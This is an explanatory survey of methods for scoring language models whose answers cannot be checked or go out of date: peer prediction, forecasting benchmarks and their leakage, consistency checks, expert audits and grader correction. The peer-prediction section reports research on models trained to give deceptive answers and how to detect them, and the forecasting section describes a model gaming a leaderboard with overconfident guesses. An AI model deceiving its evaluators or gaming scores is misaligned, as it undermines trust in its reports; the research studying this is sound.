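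### Peer prediction

Economists have long studied how to reward people for honest reports that nobody can verify. One solution, peer prediction, rewards a report for how well it helps predict other people's reports. Qiu, Carroll and Allen (2026) apply this method to language models in *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision*.

There are three roles. The source is the model whose answer is being scored. The target is a model whose answer has to be predicted. The expert is a separate model, possibly a very small one, that makes the prediction. It first estimates how likely the target's answer is without any help, then estimates again after seeing the source's answer. The source's score for that round is

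log Pr(target's answer | source's answer) − log Pr(target's answer)

The score is positive if the source's answer made the target's answer easier to predict, and negative if it made that answer harder to predict. Every model takes a turn as source and target with every expert, and a model's total is the sum of its scores as source. Experts earn a separate score for accurate probabilities, which gives them a reason to be honest too.

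This differs from a vote because the source doesn't have to agree with the target. Qiu and colleagues' intuition is that someone who solves a tricky problem can often guess where others will go wrong, but someone who falls for the trick can't describe the right solution. A well-informed answer can therefore help an expert predict less informed ones.

Their first theorem, which comes from earlier work, is that honesty is an equilibrium. If everyone else reports honestly, no participant can expect a higher score by reporting dishonestly. No other equilibrium gives anyone a higher expected score. The theorem requires all participants and experts to share a prior, meaning that before seeing any answers they agree on how likely every combination of answers is. Models with different training data won't satisfy this exactly.

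A second theorem relaxes the assumption. Priors may differ if they all come from the same distribution and differ by a limited amount, and honesty is then approximately an equilibrium when there are enough participants and experts. The required number can be large. Suppose there are four possible answers, the two constants that limit how much priors vary are both 1, and honesty has to be within 0.1 of the best possible score with 95% probability. The formula then asks for almost 1,500 participants and as many experts. (These values are only an illustration, and smaller groups may be enough in practice.)

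The experiments used far fewer models. In one experiment, Qiu and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B on 50,000 deceptive answers, which lowered its accuracy, and then retrained it to prefer answers with high peer-prediction scores. The retraining recovered most of the lost accuracy, even though the expert, SmolLM, had only 135 million parameters. Retraining on the verdicts of an ordinary grader with 7 billion parameters recovered less.

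Smaller experts were often better at telling honest models from deceptive ones. Ordinary graders did worse than chance against deceptive models 5 to 20 times their size, while peer prediction still worked when the expert was over 100 times smaller than the models. Qiu and colleagues suggest that an expert relies more on the source when it can't work out the answer alone, so a misleading source makes the expert's predictions worse and gets a lower score.

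The honest version of a model does not always outscore its deceptive version. Across 36 combinations of expert and participant, it did so on 44% to 81% of the questions, and the highest figure came from an expert larger than the models it was judging. The choice of expert also affects how well the scores detect ordinary mistakes. The correlation between a response's score and its correctness was 0.19 with an expert of half a billion parameters and −0.16 with one of 7 billion. An ordinary grader with 7 billion parameters reached 0.24.

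Two other results matter for changing facts. First, the method did best on subjects that involve reasoning. The correlation between average score and average accuracy was 0.80 in mathematics but −0.56 in general knowledge, where most questions about office-holders would belong. Second, with Mistral 7B as the expert and four participants, deceptive answers scored higher than honest ones once at least two participants were deceptive. A smaller expert, SmolLM-360M, did better. A model would generally still have gained by switching to honesty, but direct comparisons gave mixed results when three of the four participants were deceptive.

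In a related method, from *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (Wen, Ankner and colleagues, 2025), a single model labels claims as true or false so that each label is easy to predict from all the others, with a few rules against contradictions. On TruthfulQA, training on these labels worked as well as training on the correct ones. The method did no better than chance when the "correct" label was an arbitrary preference for poems that mention the sun, because nothing the model had learned pointed to that rule. Claims that were all true in 2023 would probably be as predictable from one another as claims that are all true today, so this method is unlikely to reveal which set is current.

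### Four outdated models and one current model

In a small example of how peer prediction treats an outdated majority, five models answer a question about a fact that has changed. Four give the old answer and one gives the new answer, and all five report what they believe. A single expert predicts their answers. The published procedure also pairs each model with itself, and the expert is assumed to treat this as a pairing with a separate model that gives the same answer.

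Suppose first that the expert expects models to agree. It gives the old answer a probability of 0.6 at the start, 0.9 after seeing another model give the old answer and 0.15 after seeing the new one. With natural logarithms, the totals are

outdated model: 4 · ln(0.9/0.6) + ln(0.1/0.4) = 1.622 − 1.386 = 0.24

current model: 4 · ln(0.15/0.6) + ln(0.85/0.4) = −5.545 + 0.754 = −4.79

The current model scores far lower. If all five models were outdated, each would score 2.03, so the scores would be highest when no model had the right answer.

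A second expert knows that models lag behind events. It thinks there is a 50% chance that the fact has changed and that, if it has, each model has an 80% chance of still giving the old answer. It therefore starts with a probability of 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.9 that a model will give the old answer. Seeing one model give the old answer raises its probability that another will do the same to 0.911. Seeing the new answer instead shows that the fact has changed and lowers that probability to 0.8. A third expert already knows about the change and also assumes that each model has an 80% chance of giving the old answer, so its probability stays at 0.8 whatever it sees.

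| Expert | Old answer expected at the start | After seeing the old answer | After seeing the new answer | Each outdated model's score | Current model's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expects agreement | 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.15 | 0.24 | −4.79 |
| Knows that models lag | 0.9 | 0.911 | 0.8 | −0.07 | 0.22 |
| Also knows that the fact has changed | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0 | 0 |

The current model scores highest only with the second expert. The best-informed expert can't distinguish between the models, because no answer gives it new information. A high score means that an answer was informative to the expert, not that it was correct.

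Even the current model's win depends on the self-pair, in which it predicts itself. It gains 0.69 from that pair and scores −0.47 on the four outdated targets. Without self-pairs, it would fall below the outdated models, which would score −0.08.

More generally, suppose the expert treats the models as interchangeable and expects their answers to have a positive correlation ρ. Each pair of different answers then adds ln(1 − ρ), which is negative, and each matching pair adds something positive. Without self-pairs, the current model has four mismatches and no matches, while each outdated model has one mismatch and three matches, so the current model always ranks last. With self-pairs, it can rank first only if the new answer is more common than the expert expected, meaning that the expert's starting probability for the old answer is above 0.8, the share of models that gave it.

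Longer answers could give the current model a better chance. Qiu and colleagues' experiments used responses of 300 to 1,000 words, and in a response that long a current model might mention that Hidalgo was mayor until March 2026. A small expert with no prior information about Hidalgo could then predict her name in the outdated answers. An answer containing only the new name would not help it do this. A tester could also give the expert each model's cutoff, but the old answers might then be so predictable that no source could earn much by helping to predict them.

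The honesty theorem doesn't rule out any of these outcomes. It gives models a reason to report what they believe, and the four outdated models in the example do so. The experiments on deception test a different case, in which a model hides what it believes. When models are honest but outdated, the ranking depends on how much the expert knows about lag. A tester would need some questions with known current answers to find out whether a particular expert knows enough.

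## Questions whose answers are not yet known

A tester can also ask about something that hasn't happened yet, such as the total that India's census will report, and wait for the outcome. No reference answer exists when the model responds, so none could have leaked or gone out of date.

Before asking the model a question, the tester sets the wording, the closing date and the source that will settle the answer. For example, Metaculus, a forecasting website, asked in early 2026 whether OpenAI would file to sell shares to the public before March 15. The model answers with a probability, which the tester saves. After the closing date, someone checks the source and records 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't.

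### Scoring a probability

The usual measure is the Brier score. If f is the forecast and o is the outcome (1 or 0), then

Brier score = (f − o)²

Lower scores are better. A forecast of 0.8 scores 0.04 if the event happens and 0.64 if it doesn't, while a forecast of 0.5 always scores 0.25. Testers average the scores over many questions.

The score rewards honesty. Suppose a forecaster believes that an event has probability p but reports f. The score to expect is

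p(1 − f)² + (1 − p)f² = (f − p)² + p(1 − p)

The last term doesn't depend on the report, and the first is zero only if f equals p. Someone who believes the probability is 0.8 therefore expects a score of 0.16 from reporting 0.8, 0.20 from reporting 1 and 0.25 from reporting 0.5.

Reporting its real uncertainty gives a model the best average score, but not the best chance of finishing first. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Goel and colleagues, 2025) describes a model that picks one winner of an evenly matched election and bases all its other political forecasts on that guess. The model does badly half the time, but when its guess is right, it may top the leaderboard, ahead of models that reported their real uncertainty.

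A low Brier score can also come from easy questions, so *Can LLMs Predict the Future?* (2026) recommends comparing it with the base rate, or how often such events happen. Bosse, Mühlbacher and colleagues (2026), in *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation*, had language models write 1,499 questions, of which about 29% resolved as yes. Answering 0.29 every time would have scored about 0.21. Gemini 3 Pro scored 0.134 and GPT-5 scored 0.149. Both are clearly better than 0.21, but by a smaller margin than if they were compared with 0.25, the score for always answering 0.5.

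Calibration measures whether events happen as often as a forecaster predicts. For example, events given a probability of 0.7 should happen 70% of the time. In an example from *LLM-as-a-Prophet* (2025), two events have true probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1. A forecaster who says 0.5 for both is perfectly calibrated but doesn't distinguish between them, and should expect a Brier score of 0.25. A forecaster who says 1 and 0 is slightly miscalibrated but should expect a better score of 0.10.

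Each outcome provides little information. If an event's true probability is 0.7, forecasting 0.7 instead of 0.6 improves the expected score by only 0.01. That advantage typically exceeds the usual 95% margin of error only after more than 300 independent questions of this kind.

### ForecastBench

*ForecastBench* (Karger, Chen and colleagues, 2024) describes a test that produces such questions automatically. Half of the basic questions come from forecasting sites and prediction markets. The other half come from templates applied to regularly updated data, such as whether the number of protests in Niger will rise by at least 10%. The system releases a new set every two weeks, and developers have 24 hours to submit forecasts. For the data questions, developers forecast the outcome at up to eight dates, from a week to ten years ahead. A program looks up the outcomes every night, much as LiveSearch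 recomputes its key.

In 2024, the best models forecast about as well as the public and clearly worse than superforecasters, people with an outstanding record in forecasting tournaments. By July 2026, several AI systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*. The leading system, from Cassi AI, ranked above superforecasters on the market questions.

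The superforecasters made their predictions in July 2024, so the institute has to use statistical extrapolation to compare them with current models. It says this method grows less reliable over time. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects to the method and adds that superforecasters normally work in teams and update their forecasts. Both points are fair, though Good Judgment has a financial interest because it sells such forecasts.

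A more serious problem is that the prompt for a market question includes a recent market price, which is already a good forecast. In *The Copier Line*, Dominus (2026) reanalyzed the market questions and found that 442 of 527 entries scored significantly worse than the market price. None scored significantly better after a correction for the number of tests. Cassi's system and the superforecasters came closest, and each would have scored significantly better than the price if it had been the only entry tested.

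Dominus also compared the institute's baseline models with and without access to the market price, using an index where higher is better and a constant forecast of 50% scores 50. Without the price, the models typically scored 51.5. With it, they scored 68.1, but copying the price unchanged would have scored 70.9. The market results are therefore weak evidence of what most of these models could predict on their own.

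Forecasting scores from different dates are also hard to compare. The superforecasters' index fell from 80.3 in April 2026 to 75.6 in August, although their forecasts hadn't changed. The index depends on the difficulty of all the resolved market questions, and that pool had become harder.

### Bots against professionals

Metaculus runs tournaments in which developers' forecasting programs, or bots, compete with each other and with ten professional forecasters. In spring 2026, the bots answered 297 scored questions, and the professionals answered 99 of them. Metaculus hid the professionals' forecasts so that the bots couldn't copy them. It picked a team of the ten best bots based on the questions the professionals didn't answer, so that lucky guesses on the 99 shared questions couldn't affect which bots were chosen. It then combined each team's forecasts, using the median for yes-or-no questions,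 and compared the two teams question by question.

| Season | Bot team's average score against the professionals |
|---|---|
| Q3 2024 | −11.3 |
| Q4 2024 | −8.9 |
| Q1 2025 | −17.7 |
| Q2 2025 | −20.03 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 |

The latest figures come from *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026). Metaculus's scores use logarithms instead of squares. On a yes-or-no question, a 20-point lead for the professionals means they gave the actual outcome a probability about 22% higher than the bots did, such as 61% instead of 50%. The summer lead was only 0.26 points, with a p-value of 0.935, so the result is a statistical tie.

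Individual professionals still took the top four places in the summer and six of the top ten. A team of all 274 bots scored −12.08, so adding weaker bots made the combined forecast worse.

This comparison avoids ForecastBench's problem with old human forecasts because both teams answer the same questions at about the same time. But it covers only events that resolve within a few months, and about 100 questions are too few to detect small differences.

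### Waiting for outcomes and deciding them

The main drawback of these questions is delay. A new system can join ForecastBench's main leaderboard only after 50 days, although preliminary results on the data questions arrive after about ten days. Nobody can score a ten-year forecast in time to choose between today's models.

Grading the answers also requires deciding what happened. Bosse and colleagues used three copies of a Gemini 3 Pro agent to search for each outcome, with Claude Opus 4.5 as a tiebreaker. An expert checked 100 of the decisions and found four errors. Two outcomes were wrong, and the system should have annulled two other questions. It had correctly annulled one other question. All three lacked the necessary data, one because a US government shutdown had stopped the data collection and the other two because the specified sources didn't publish it. The Gemini agents alone would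 not have annulled any of the 1,499 questions.

Bosse and colleagues estimate that about 4% of their questions need annulling, compared with about 8% historically on Metaculus, where people write the questions. Careful checking took an expert 13 minutes per question.

Incorrectly recorded outcomes do the most harm to the scores of forecasters who are confident and right. If a forecaster gave the true outcome a probability of f, recording the opposite outcome raises their Brier score, where lower is better, by 2f − 1. If 2% of outcomes are recorded incorrectly, the average score rises by 0.018 for a model that gives every true outcome a probability of 0.95, and by 0.008 for one that gives 0.7. That difference of 0.01 is two-thirds of the 0.015 gap between Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.

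### Replaying old questions

To avoid waiting for questions to resolve, researchers often use ones that already have and ask a model to answer as if it were still a date before the answers were known. This brings back the risk of leakage, because the answers now exist.

The choice of questions can reveal some answers. Paleka and colleagues give the example of a 2021 question about whether Queen Elizabeth would live to be 100. A model given the current date in a 2025 test can infer that the answer is no, because the question has already resolved and she would not have turned 100 until 2026. Testers can avoid this by using only questions that would have resolved by the test date whatever the outcome.

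If the model can search, researchers usually restrict the results to pages from before the question opened. In *Temporal Leakage in Search-Engine Date-Filtered Web Retrieval*, El Lahib, Xia and colleagues (2026) tested these date filters on about 390 old Metaculus questions, using a language model to judge whether each page contained later information.

| Share of questions with at least one such page | Google | DuckDuckGo |
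|---|---|---|
| Page gives strong evidence from after the cutoff | 71% | 81% |
| Page directly reveals the answer | 41% | 55% |

Search results can reveal the answer to a forecasting question when an old page contains newer information. For a question about whether North Korea would launch another intercontinental missile before 2024, one result was a 2017 page that its owners had kept updating through 2023, and another was a 2016 article with a sidebar about a launch in December 2023. Checking a page's date doesn't always help, since one page marked as last updated in 2020 mentioned Finland joining NATO in 2023. Missing information can also reveal an answer. A timeline of conflict between the US and Iran ran to 2025 and listed no war, which suggested the answer to a question about war by 2024.

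El Lahib and colleagues then gave the model gpt-oss-120b different sets of pages for 93 questions. Its Brier score was 0.242 with clean pages, about the same as with no pages, and 0.108 with pages that contained strong or direct leaks. They had picked questions for which at least one page revealed the answer, so leaks would inflate accuracy less on average in a replayed test.

These results also affect the dated labels in JSFactCheckBench, because a date filter alone won't recreate the web as of the reference date. El Lahib and colleagues recommend saved, dated copies of pages. *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* (2026) instead keeps live search but adds other defenses, including using a language model to screen each result and blocking the sites that settle the questions.

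Leaks can also come from training data. Zhang and Stadie (2026), in *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting*, model a partial leak as a weight w that pulls the forecast towards the outcome:

forecast = (1 − w) · honest forecast + w · outcome

If leaked information moves a model's forecast a fraction w of the way toward the actual outcome, its Brier score falls by a fraction w(2 − w). For example, a model that would assign 0.6 to an event that happened, without the leak, would score 0.16. With w = 0.5, it assigns 0.8 and scores 0.04, which gives it three-quarters of the improvement it would get from knowing the answer.

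Testers commonly look for such leaks by comparing a model's scores on questions from before and after its knowledge cutoff. Zhang and Stadie tested five leading models using only questions that resolved at least 30 days after each model's cutoff. None of the models could have memorized the answers, but four still did significantly better on the earlier questions, because a model knows more about the period close to its cutoff. Zhang and Stadie suggest looking for a sudden jump in scores exactly at the cutoff, or comparing the model with another that can't have seen the outcomes.

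### Predicting a change and knowing the present

A model can forecast well without up-to-date stored knowledge. The prompt for Metaculus's own bots includes today's date, the background to the question, a summary of recent news, and advice to give extra weight to the status quo. This is sensible for forecasting, but it means the model doesn't have to notice for itself that a fact may have changed, which is the difficulty Phukan and colleagues measured.

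A poor score is also ambiguous, because the model may have misjudged what would happen or started from an outdated fact. Asking about a nearer date partly separates the two. If people hold an office for four years on average, the decay model gives a 0.5% chance of a change within a week, so asking who will be mayor of Paris next Friday mostly tests whether the model knows who is mayor now. Looking up the current mayor and marking the answer today would be a simpler way to test that.

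### Checks before the outcome is known

Some faults in a set of forecasts are visible before the outcome is known. If a model gives each of two parties a 60% chance of winning the same election, at least one of the forecasts must be wrong. Someone could sell the model a bet on each party for 60 cents, with each bet paying $1 if that party wins. The seller would collect $1.20 and pay out at most $1.

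In *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024) turned this idea into ten checks and measured each violation by the profit a bettor could guarantee from it. They then compared the violations with the models' later Brier scores, using 242 questions from forecasting sites and 1,000 that a language model wrote from news articles. A positive correlation in the table means that less consistent models forecast less accurately.

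| Check | Correlation, forecasting sites | Correlation, news questions |
|---|---|---|
| P(A) + P(not A) = 1 | 0.60 | −0.36 |
| Same probability after rewording | 0.57 | 0.13 |
| P(A or B) = P(A) + P(B but not A) | 0.20 | 0.63 |
| P(A) · P(B if A) = P(A and B) | 0.92 | 0.71 |
| The same rule with three events | 0.78 | 0.75 |
| All ten checks combined | 0.62 | 0.49 |

The check on an event and its opposite is the easiest to run, but its correlation has opposite signs on the two sets. A model can also pass it by answering 50% to everything. The last three individual checks in the table would detect this. Such a model would give 0.5 for both events happening, but 0.5 × 0.5 is 0.25. These three checks also had the highest correlations of the ten on the news questions.

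The correlation of 0.92 is probably partly luck, because it is the highest of many and comes from a small group of 2024 models. More capable models also tend to be more consistent and more accurate. Error rates on a general knowledge test had correlations of 0.55 and 0.38 with the same Brier scores, not far below those of the combined checks.

The correlation between consistency and accuracy may disappear once developers optimize for consistency. Paleka and colleagues adjusted GPT-4o-mini's forecasts to remove the inconsistencies that a check had found. The forecasts became more consistent on that check, but they did not reliably become more consistent on other checks or more accurate.

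Recent models still fail tests of whether their probabilities are consistent. In *Beyond Calibration* (2026), the probabilities that Qwen3.8-27B stated for a claim and its negation should have added up to 1, but their sum was off by 0.12 on average. Andrews and Sarkar (2026) found in *Dutch Books for Language Models* that forecasts about share returns were substantially inconsistent, and that irrelevant details in the prompt could make the inconsistency ten times worse.

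Consistency checks may be most useful for conditional questions, which *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) lists among the remaining challenges for AI forecasters. One example is how a Democratic victory in the next election would affect the chance of a stock market crash. If the Democrats lose, nobody will learn what would have happened after a victory, but a tester can still check whether the model's probabilities are consistent with each other.

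An outdated model can still pass a consistency check. If it treats Anne Hidalgo as the current mayor of Paris, it might assign a 95% chance that she will be in office at the end of 2026 and a 5% chance that she won't. The two probabilities add up to one, but if she is still out of office when the year ends, each forecast will have a Brier score of 0.90.

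## Using a small amount of fresh human checking

Outdated models can be consistent and agree with one another, so someone eventually has to compare their answers with current facts. People can do this even for facts that no database covers, but they are slow and expensive. There are two main ways to reduce the human work needed. People can review only the answer-key entries that a model disputes, or they can check a small random sample of answers and use it to correct an automatic grader's score.

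### Letting models challenge the key

Huang and colleagues call the first approach audit-then-score. They developed it for their test of fact-checking systems, which has 944 claims from long research reports written by language models. For each claim, the answer key stores a verdict and the reasons for it. The procedure has five steps.

1. A model, the challenger, gives a verdict on every claim.
2. Where its verdict differs from the key's, it submits its evidence and reasoning.
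3. An auditor, either a human expert or a trusted model, compares the two sets of reasons and accepts the challenge only if the new ones are stronger.
4. The maintainers apply the accepted changes and save the result as a new version of the key.
5. Only then does the program score the challenger, using the new version.

In an ordinary test, a model that contradicts a wrong entry in the answer key loses a point, and usually nobody rechecks the entry. Here the model gets the point if the auditor finds its evidence convincing. Because the key can change, a score is hard to interpret without knowing which version was used. To compare models over time, a tester has to use one frozen version for all of them or regrade their saved answers when the key changes.

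### How often the experts were wrong

To test the procedure, Huang and colleagues recruited PhD students to check claims in their own specialties. A quarter of the claims, 143 in all, were hidden tests with known answers. The researchers made 120 of these by inserting an error into a real sentence from a report. In one, they swapped the findings of two papers, and in another, they changed "one per 1,000 bacterial cells" to one in 300. For the true claims, they chose narrow statements with a citation, and both a language model and a person confirmed that the source supported them.

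Working alone, the experts judged 60.8% of the hidden claims correctly. This low score isn't a general measure of expert accuracy, because 84% of the hidden claims contained planted errors. Someone who rejected every claim would have scored 84%. Only 23 of the claims were true, so at least 33 of the experts' 56 mistakes were planted errors they missed. They probably expected most claims to be true, as most of the ordinary ones were.

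The experts then audited three challengers in turn, each stronger than the last. The experts' accuracy on the hidden claims rose to 80.4%, 85.3% and finally 90.9%. Amazon's *Ground truth is a process, not a dataset*, an account by the same team, attributes the improvement to the easier task of comparing two concrete cases instead of starting from scratch.

The experts also saw the same claims again in each round, so a second look might have helped by itself. The results of the first audit suggest it didn't help much.

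| Expert alone | Challenger | Expert after the audit | Share of hidden claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | Right | 44.8% |
| Wrong | Right | Right | 22.4% |
| Right | Wrong | Right | 13.3% |
| Wrong | Wrong | Wrong | 11.2% |
| Wrong | Right | Wrong | 5.6% |
| Right | Wrong | Wrong | 2.8% |

The experts corrected 80% of their own mistakes when the challenger was right and none when it was also wrong. They kept their correct verdicts 83% of the time when the challenger was wrong, so they weren't simply deferring to it.

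The project took more than 400 hours of expert work, with less time spent on the audits than on the initial labeling. On the test claims, the initial labeling took 65.5% of the experts' time and the last audit took less than 6%, because fewer claims needed attention each time. Skipping some disputes saves more work but lowers accuracy. In a replay of the data, reviewing a random half of the disputes in each round gave a final accuracy of 85.3%, and reviewing a quarter gave 76.2%.

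Older answer keys also contain many doubtful expert labels. In SciFact, a set of scientific claims paired with paper abstracts, the verdicts from Huang and colleagues' checker differed from 29 of 188 labels. In 12 of those cases, the abstract didn't support the label. In ExpertQA, where specialists had marked sentences from model answers as definitely correct or incorrect, the checker's verdicts differed from 90 of 200 labels. Experts then judged 30 of these 90 cases without seeing the label or the checker's verdict, and agreed with the checker's verdict in 28. But ExpertQA doesn't record the original annotators' reasons, so it is hard to be sure which judgments were right.

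### Outdated entries that nobody disputes

This study is about claims that are hard to check, not facts that change. Huang and colleagues themselves distinguish their method from tests such as FreshQA, which follow changes in the world. But a challenge can also reveal an outdated entry. SciFact labels as true a claim that ADHD drugs don't increase the risk of serious cardiovascular events in young and middle-aged adults, which matches a 2011 study. The checker disputed the label, citing newer research with longer follow-up that found a modest increase in cardiovascular disease. (The newer research covers a broader range of conditions, so the old label may not be simply wrong.)

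The procedure has a serious weakness. If the key and the challenger make the same mistake, there is no dispute, so nobody reviews the entry (fourth row of the table). This is especially likely with outdated facts, because a challenger with an old cutoff tends to give the same outdated answers as the key.

Suppose an answer key lists the holders of 100 offices, and 12 of those holders have changed since its last update. A challenger whose information covers nine of the changes will dispute those nine entries and miss the other three. If its information covers none of them, it will dispute nothing, and the key will appear to have passed an audit.

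Huang and colleagues plan to have experts re-audit the key once accepted changes exceed 5% of its verdicts. This guards against drift towards the challengers' way of reasoning, but it won't help if the key goes out of date and nobody disputes it, because there will be no accepted changes to count. Maintainers also need to check some undisputed entries, starting with those whose answers tend to change fastest. It also helps to use challengers that search current sources, and to include some recent changes among the hidden claims to see whether the challengers notice them.

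### Correcting a grader with a random sample

The second approach corrects the average of the grader's verdicts without changing the individual verdicts. *Prediction-Powered Inference* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2023) showed how to combine many easily obtained predictions with a few trusted measurements. For averages, this method is the same as the difference estimator, which survey statisticians already used.

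Let gᵢ be the grader's verdict on answer i and hᵢ the human verdict, with 1 for correct and 0 for incorrect. The grader marks all N answers, and people check a random n of them. The estimate is

corrected accuracy = average of gᵢ over all N answers + average of (hᵢ − gᵢ) over the n checked answers

The first term is precise but may be biased. The second estimates the bias and removes it.

Suppose a grader passes 82% of 10,000 answers. People look up the current facts for 200 of them and get these results.

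| | People say correct | People say incorrect |
|---|---|---|
| Grader passes | 144 | 20 |
| Grader fails | 4 | 32 |

The grader wrongly passed 20 answers and wrongly failed 4, so the average of hᵢ − gᵢ is (4 − 20)/200, or −8 percentage points. The corrected accuracy is 82% − 8%, or 74%.

The 95% margin of error depends on how much the differences vary (a variance of 0.1136 here) and how much the grader's verdicts vary (0.1476):

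1.96 · √(0.1136/200 + 0.1476/10,000) = 4.7 points

The 200 human labels alone also give 74% (148 correct answers), but with a margin of 6.1 points. Reducing that margin to 4.7 points without the grader would take about 330 human labels, so the grader saves about 130 checks. Almost all the remaining uncertainty comes from the 200 labels, so having the grader mark a million answers instead of 10,000 would reduce the margin by less than 0.1 points.

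The correction is still worth making when the grader agrees well with people, as this one does on 88% of the answers. *Limits to Scalable Evaluation at the Frontier* (Dorner, Nastl and Hardt, 2025) shows that a grader with 88% agreement can still be biased by up to 12 points in either direction. If the bias can also differ between models, the uncorrected scores reliably rank only models more than 24 points apart.

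*How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (Arawjo, 2026) gives a simulated example in which a grader compares two versions of a writing tool. One version is better by 1.5 points out of 25, but it writes shorter texts, and the grader favors long ones. On 60 pairs of texts, the grader scores the better version 0.08 points lower than the other. After a correction based on 15 human-scored pairs, the better version is 1.43 points ahead. The agreement check did not reveal the problem, because the grader's agreement with the human scores was 0.83 on a scale where 1 is perfect.

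### When the gain disappears

The correction saves human work only if the grader's verdicts predict the human ones well enough. Suppose the grader in the example had wrongly passed 28 answers and wrongly failed 12. Its bias would still be 8 points and the corrected accuracy still 74%, but the margin of error would be 6.1 points, no better than with the human labels alone. This grader would agree with people 80% of the time. With a slightly worse grader, the corrected estimate would be less precise than one based only on the human labels.

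*PPI++* (2023) avoids that outcome by weighting the grader between zero and one according to how useful it is. In the original example, the best weight is about 0.75, which reduces the margin from 4.7 to 4.5 points. With the worse grader, the best weight is about 0.5, which reduces the margin from 6.1 to 5.5 points.

With the best weight, the value of the grader depends on ρ, the correlation between its verdicts and the human ones. Arawjo gives the formula

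effective number of labels = n / (1 − ρ² · (1 − n/N))

In the original example, ρ² is 0.45, so the 200 labels are worth about 359. In Arawjo's simulations, labels were worth on average about 1.5 times their number at a ρ² of 0.4 and 2.3 times at 0.6. At 0.2, they were worth only 1.06 times their number in the worst case, and Arawjo recommends not using a grader with a ρ² below 0.2.

Strong models are the hardest to test this way. Dorner and colleagues prove that ρ² can't exceed 0.5 if the grader's verdicts are no more accurate than the tested model's answers. The grader can then at most double the effective number of human labels, however many answers it marks.

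Suppose a model answers 95% of questions correctly, and a grader is right about 95% of both the correct and the incorrect answers. Out of 10,000 answers, the grader fails 475 of the 500 incorrect ones and also 475 of the 9,500 correct ones. Half of the answers it fails are therefore correct, and it can make each human label at most as informative as 1.8 labels would be without the grader. An old grader marking a newer model's answers about recent events without an answer key may well be less accurate than the model.

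Dorner and colleagues also calculated the largest possible gains on two existing tests. The gains stayed below a factor of two unless a leading model graded a much weaker one. In the earlier studies they reviewed, gains rarely exceeded 50%. Gains were somewhat larger when the grader gave a probability instead of a pass or fail, but they stayed below a factor of two when the tested model was stronger than the grader.

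Some newer variants use more information. *Do More Predictions Improve Statistical Inference?* (2026) trains a classifier to identify verdicts likely to match human ones. In its test data, GPT-5.2's choice of the better of two answers matched the human choice only 68% of the time, so many verdicts needed filtering out.

*Conditional Evaluation of Language Models with Cheap Auxiliary Signals* (Zhang, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) presents LACE, a method that estimates accuracy separately for groups of questions, such as each school subject. LACE combines several signals, including graders' scores, the tested model's confidence and disagreement between grading prompts. The paper reports efficiency gains of 2.73 to 11.03 times across eight tests. By its formula, an elevenfold gain means that the signals explain at least 91% of the variation in correctness within a group. The signals seem unlikely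 to explain that much for facts that changed after all the models' cutoffs, because confidence and agreement are poor indicators of correctness there.

### Why the sample has to be random

The correction assumes that the grader makes the same kinds of mistakes on the unchecked answers as on the checked ones. Random selection, which Arawjo calls "not optional", makes this true on average.

Suppose 20 of the 200 checked answers concern facts that changed after the grader's cutoff. The grader wrongly passed 13 of these and wrongly failed one, a bias of 60 points. On the other 180, it wrongly passed seven and wrongly failed three, a bias of about 2 points. If people had checked only answers about unchanged facts, perhaps by reusing labels from an older test, the corrected accuracy would have been 80% instead of 74%. If they had checked only answers about changed facts, it would have been 22%.

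A tester may still want to check more answers about changed facts, since 20 labels are too few to measure accuracy on them. At an accuracy near 50%, the margin of error would be about 22 points. The tester can draw 100 answers at random from each group and weight the results by the groups' true sizes. In this example, the overall bias is 0.1 × 60 + 0.9 × 2.2, or 8 points, as before. This works only if the tester can tell which group each answer belongs to before anyone checks it.

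The tester also can't use the same labels to improve the grader. If someone rewrites the grading prompt until it handles the 200 checked answers well, the grader will look better on those than on the other 9,800, and the correction will be too small. *Demystifying Prediction Powered Inference* (2026) makes the more general point that a poor grader only reduces the precision of the estimate, as long as its verdicts don't depend on the labeled data. Arawjo recommends tuning the grader on separate data and then collecting at least 30 human labels for each model or version being compared.

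### Why the correction expires

A correction describes one grader's mistakes on one model's answers as of one date, and it can fail when any of the three changes.

The date matters because the human labels go out of date too. In the hypothetical 1,000-question key used to illustrate the decay model, 14.5% of the answers had changed after three months. If the tested model was as accurate on those questions as on the rest, its saved answers would now be about 63% correct instead of 74%. A grader that relies on stored knowledge would still pass 82% of them, and the correction based on the old labels would still subtract 8 points, so the estimate would stay at 74% until people checked the answers again.

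Reusing a correction for another model is also risky. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) uses an older formula from disease screening, which seems to allow this. It needs the grader's sensitivity (the share of correct answers it passes) and specificity (the share of incorrect answers it fails):

corrected accuracy = (pass rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

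In the example, sensitivity is 144/148 and specificity is 32/52, so the formula also gives 74%. If the same grader passes 90% of a second model's answers, the formula gives 87.6%, while subtracting the old 8 points gives 82%. The formula is right if the grader's sensitivity and specificity are the same for both models, and subtraction is right if the grader's overall bias is the same. Without new labels, the tester can't tell whether either assumption holds.

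Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, tested the first assumption on questions with known answers. In biology, Gemma 3 was actually 4.8 points more accurate than Qwen 2.5. With one correction shared by both models, Gemma appeared to be 33 points behind using one grader and 22 using the other. Both graders were much worse at telling correct answers from incorrect ones for Gemma than for Qwen. With separate labels for each model and the *PPI++* method, Gemma came out 15 and 14 points ahead, which was the right direction but still far too large a gap.

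A grader with outdated knowledge is likely to make different mistakes on an old model's answers than on a new model's, so each model needs its own checked sample. If two models' scores each have a margin of error of 4.7 points and the samples are independent, the difference between their scores has a margin of 6.7 points, which is too wide to separate many leading models.

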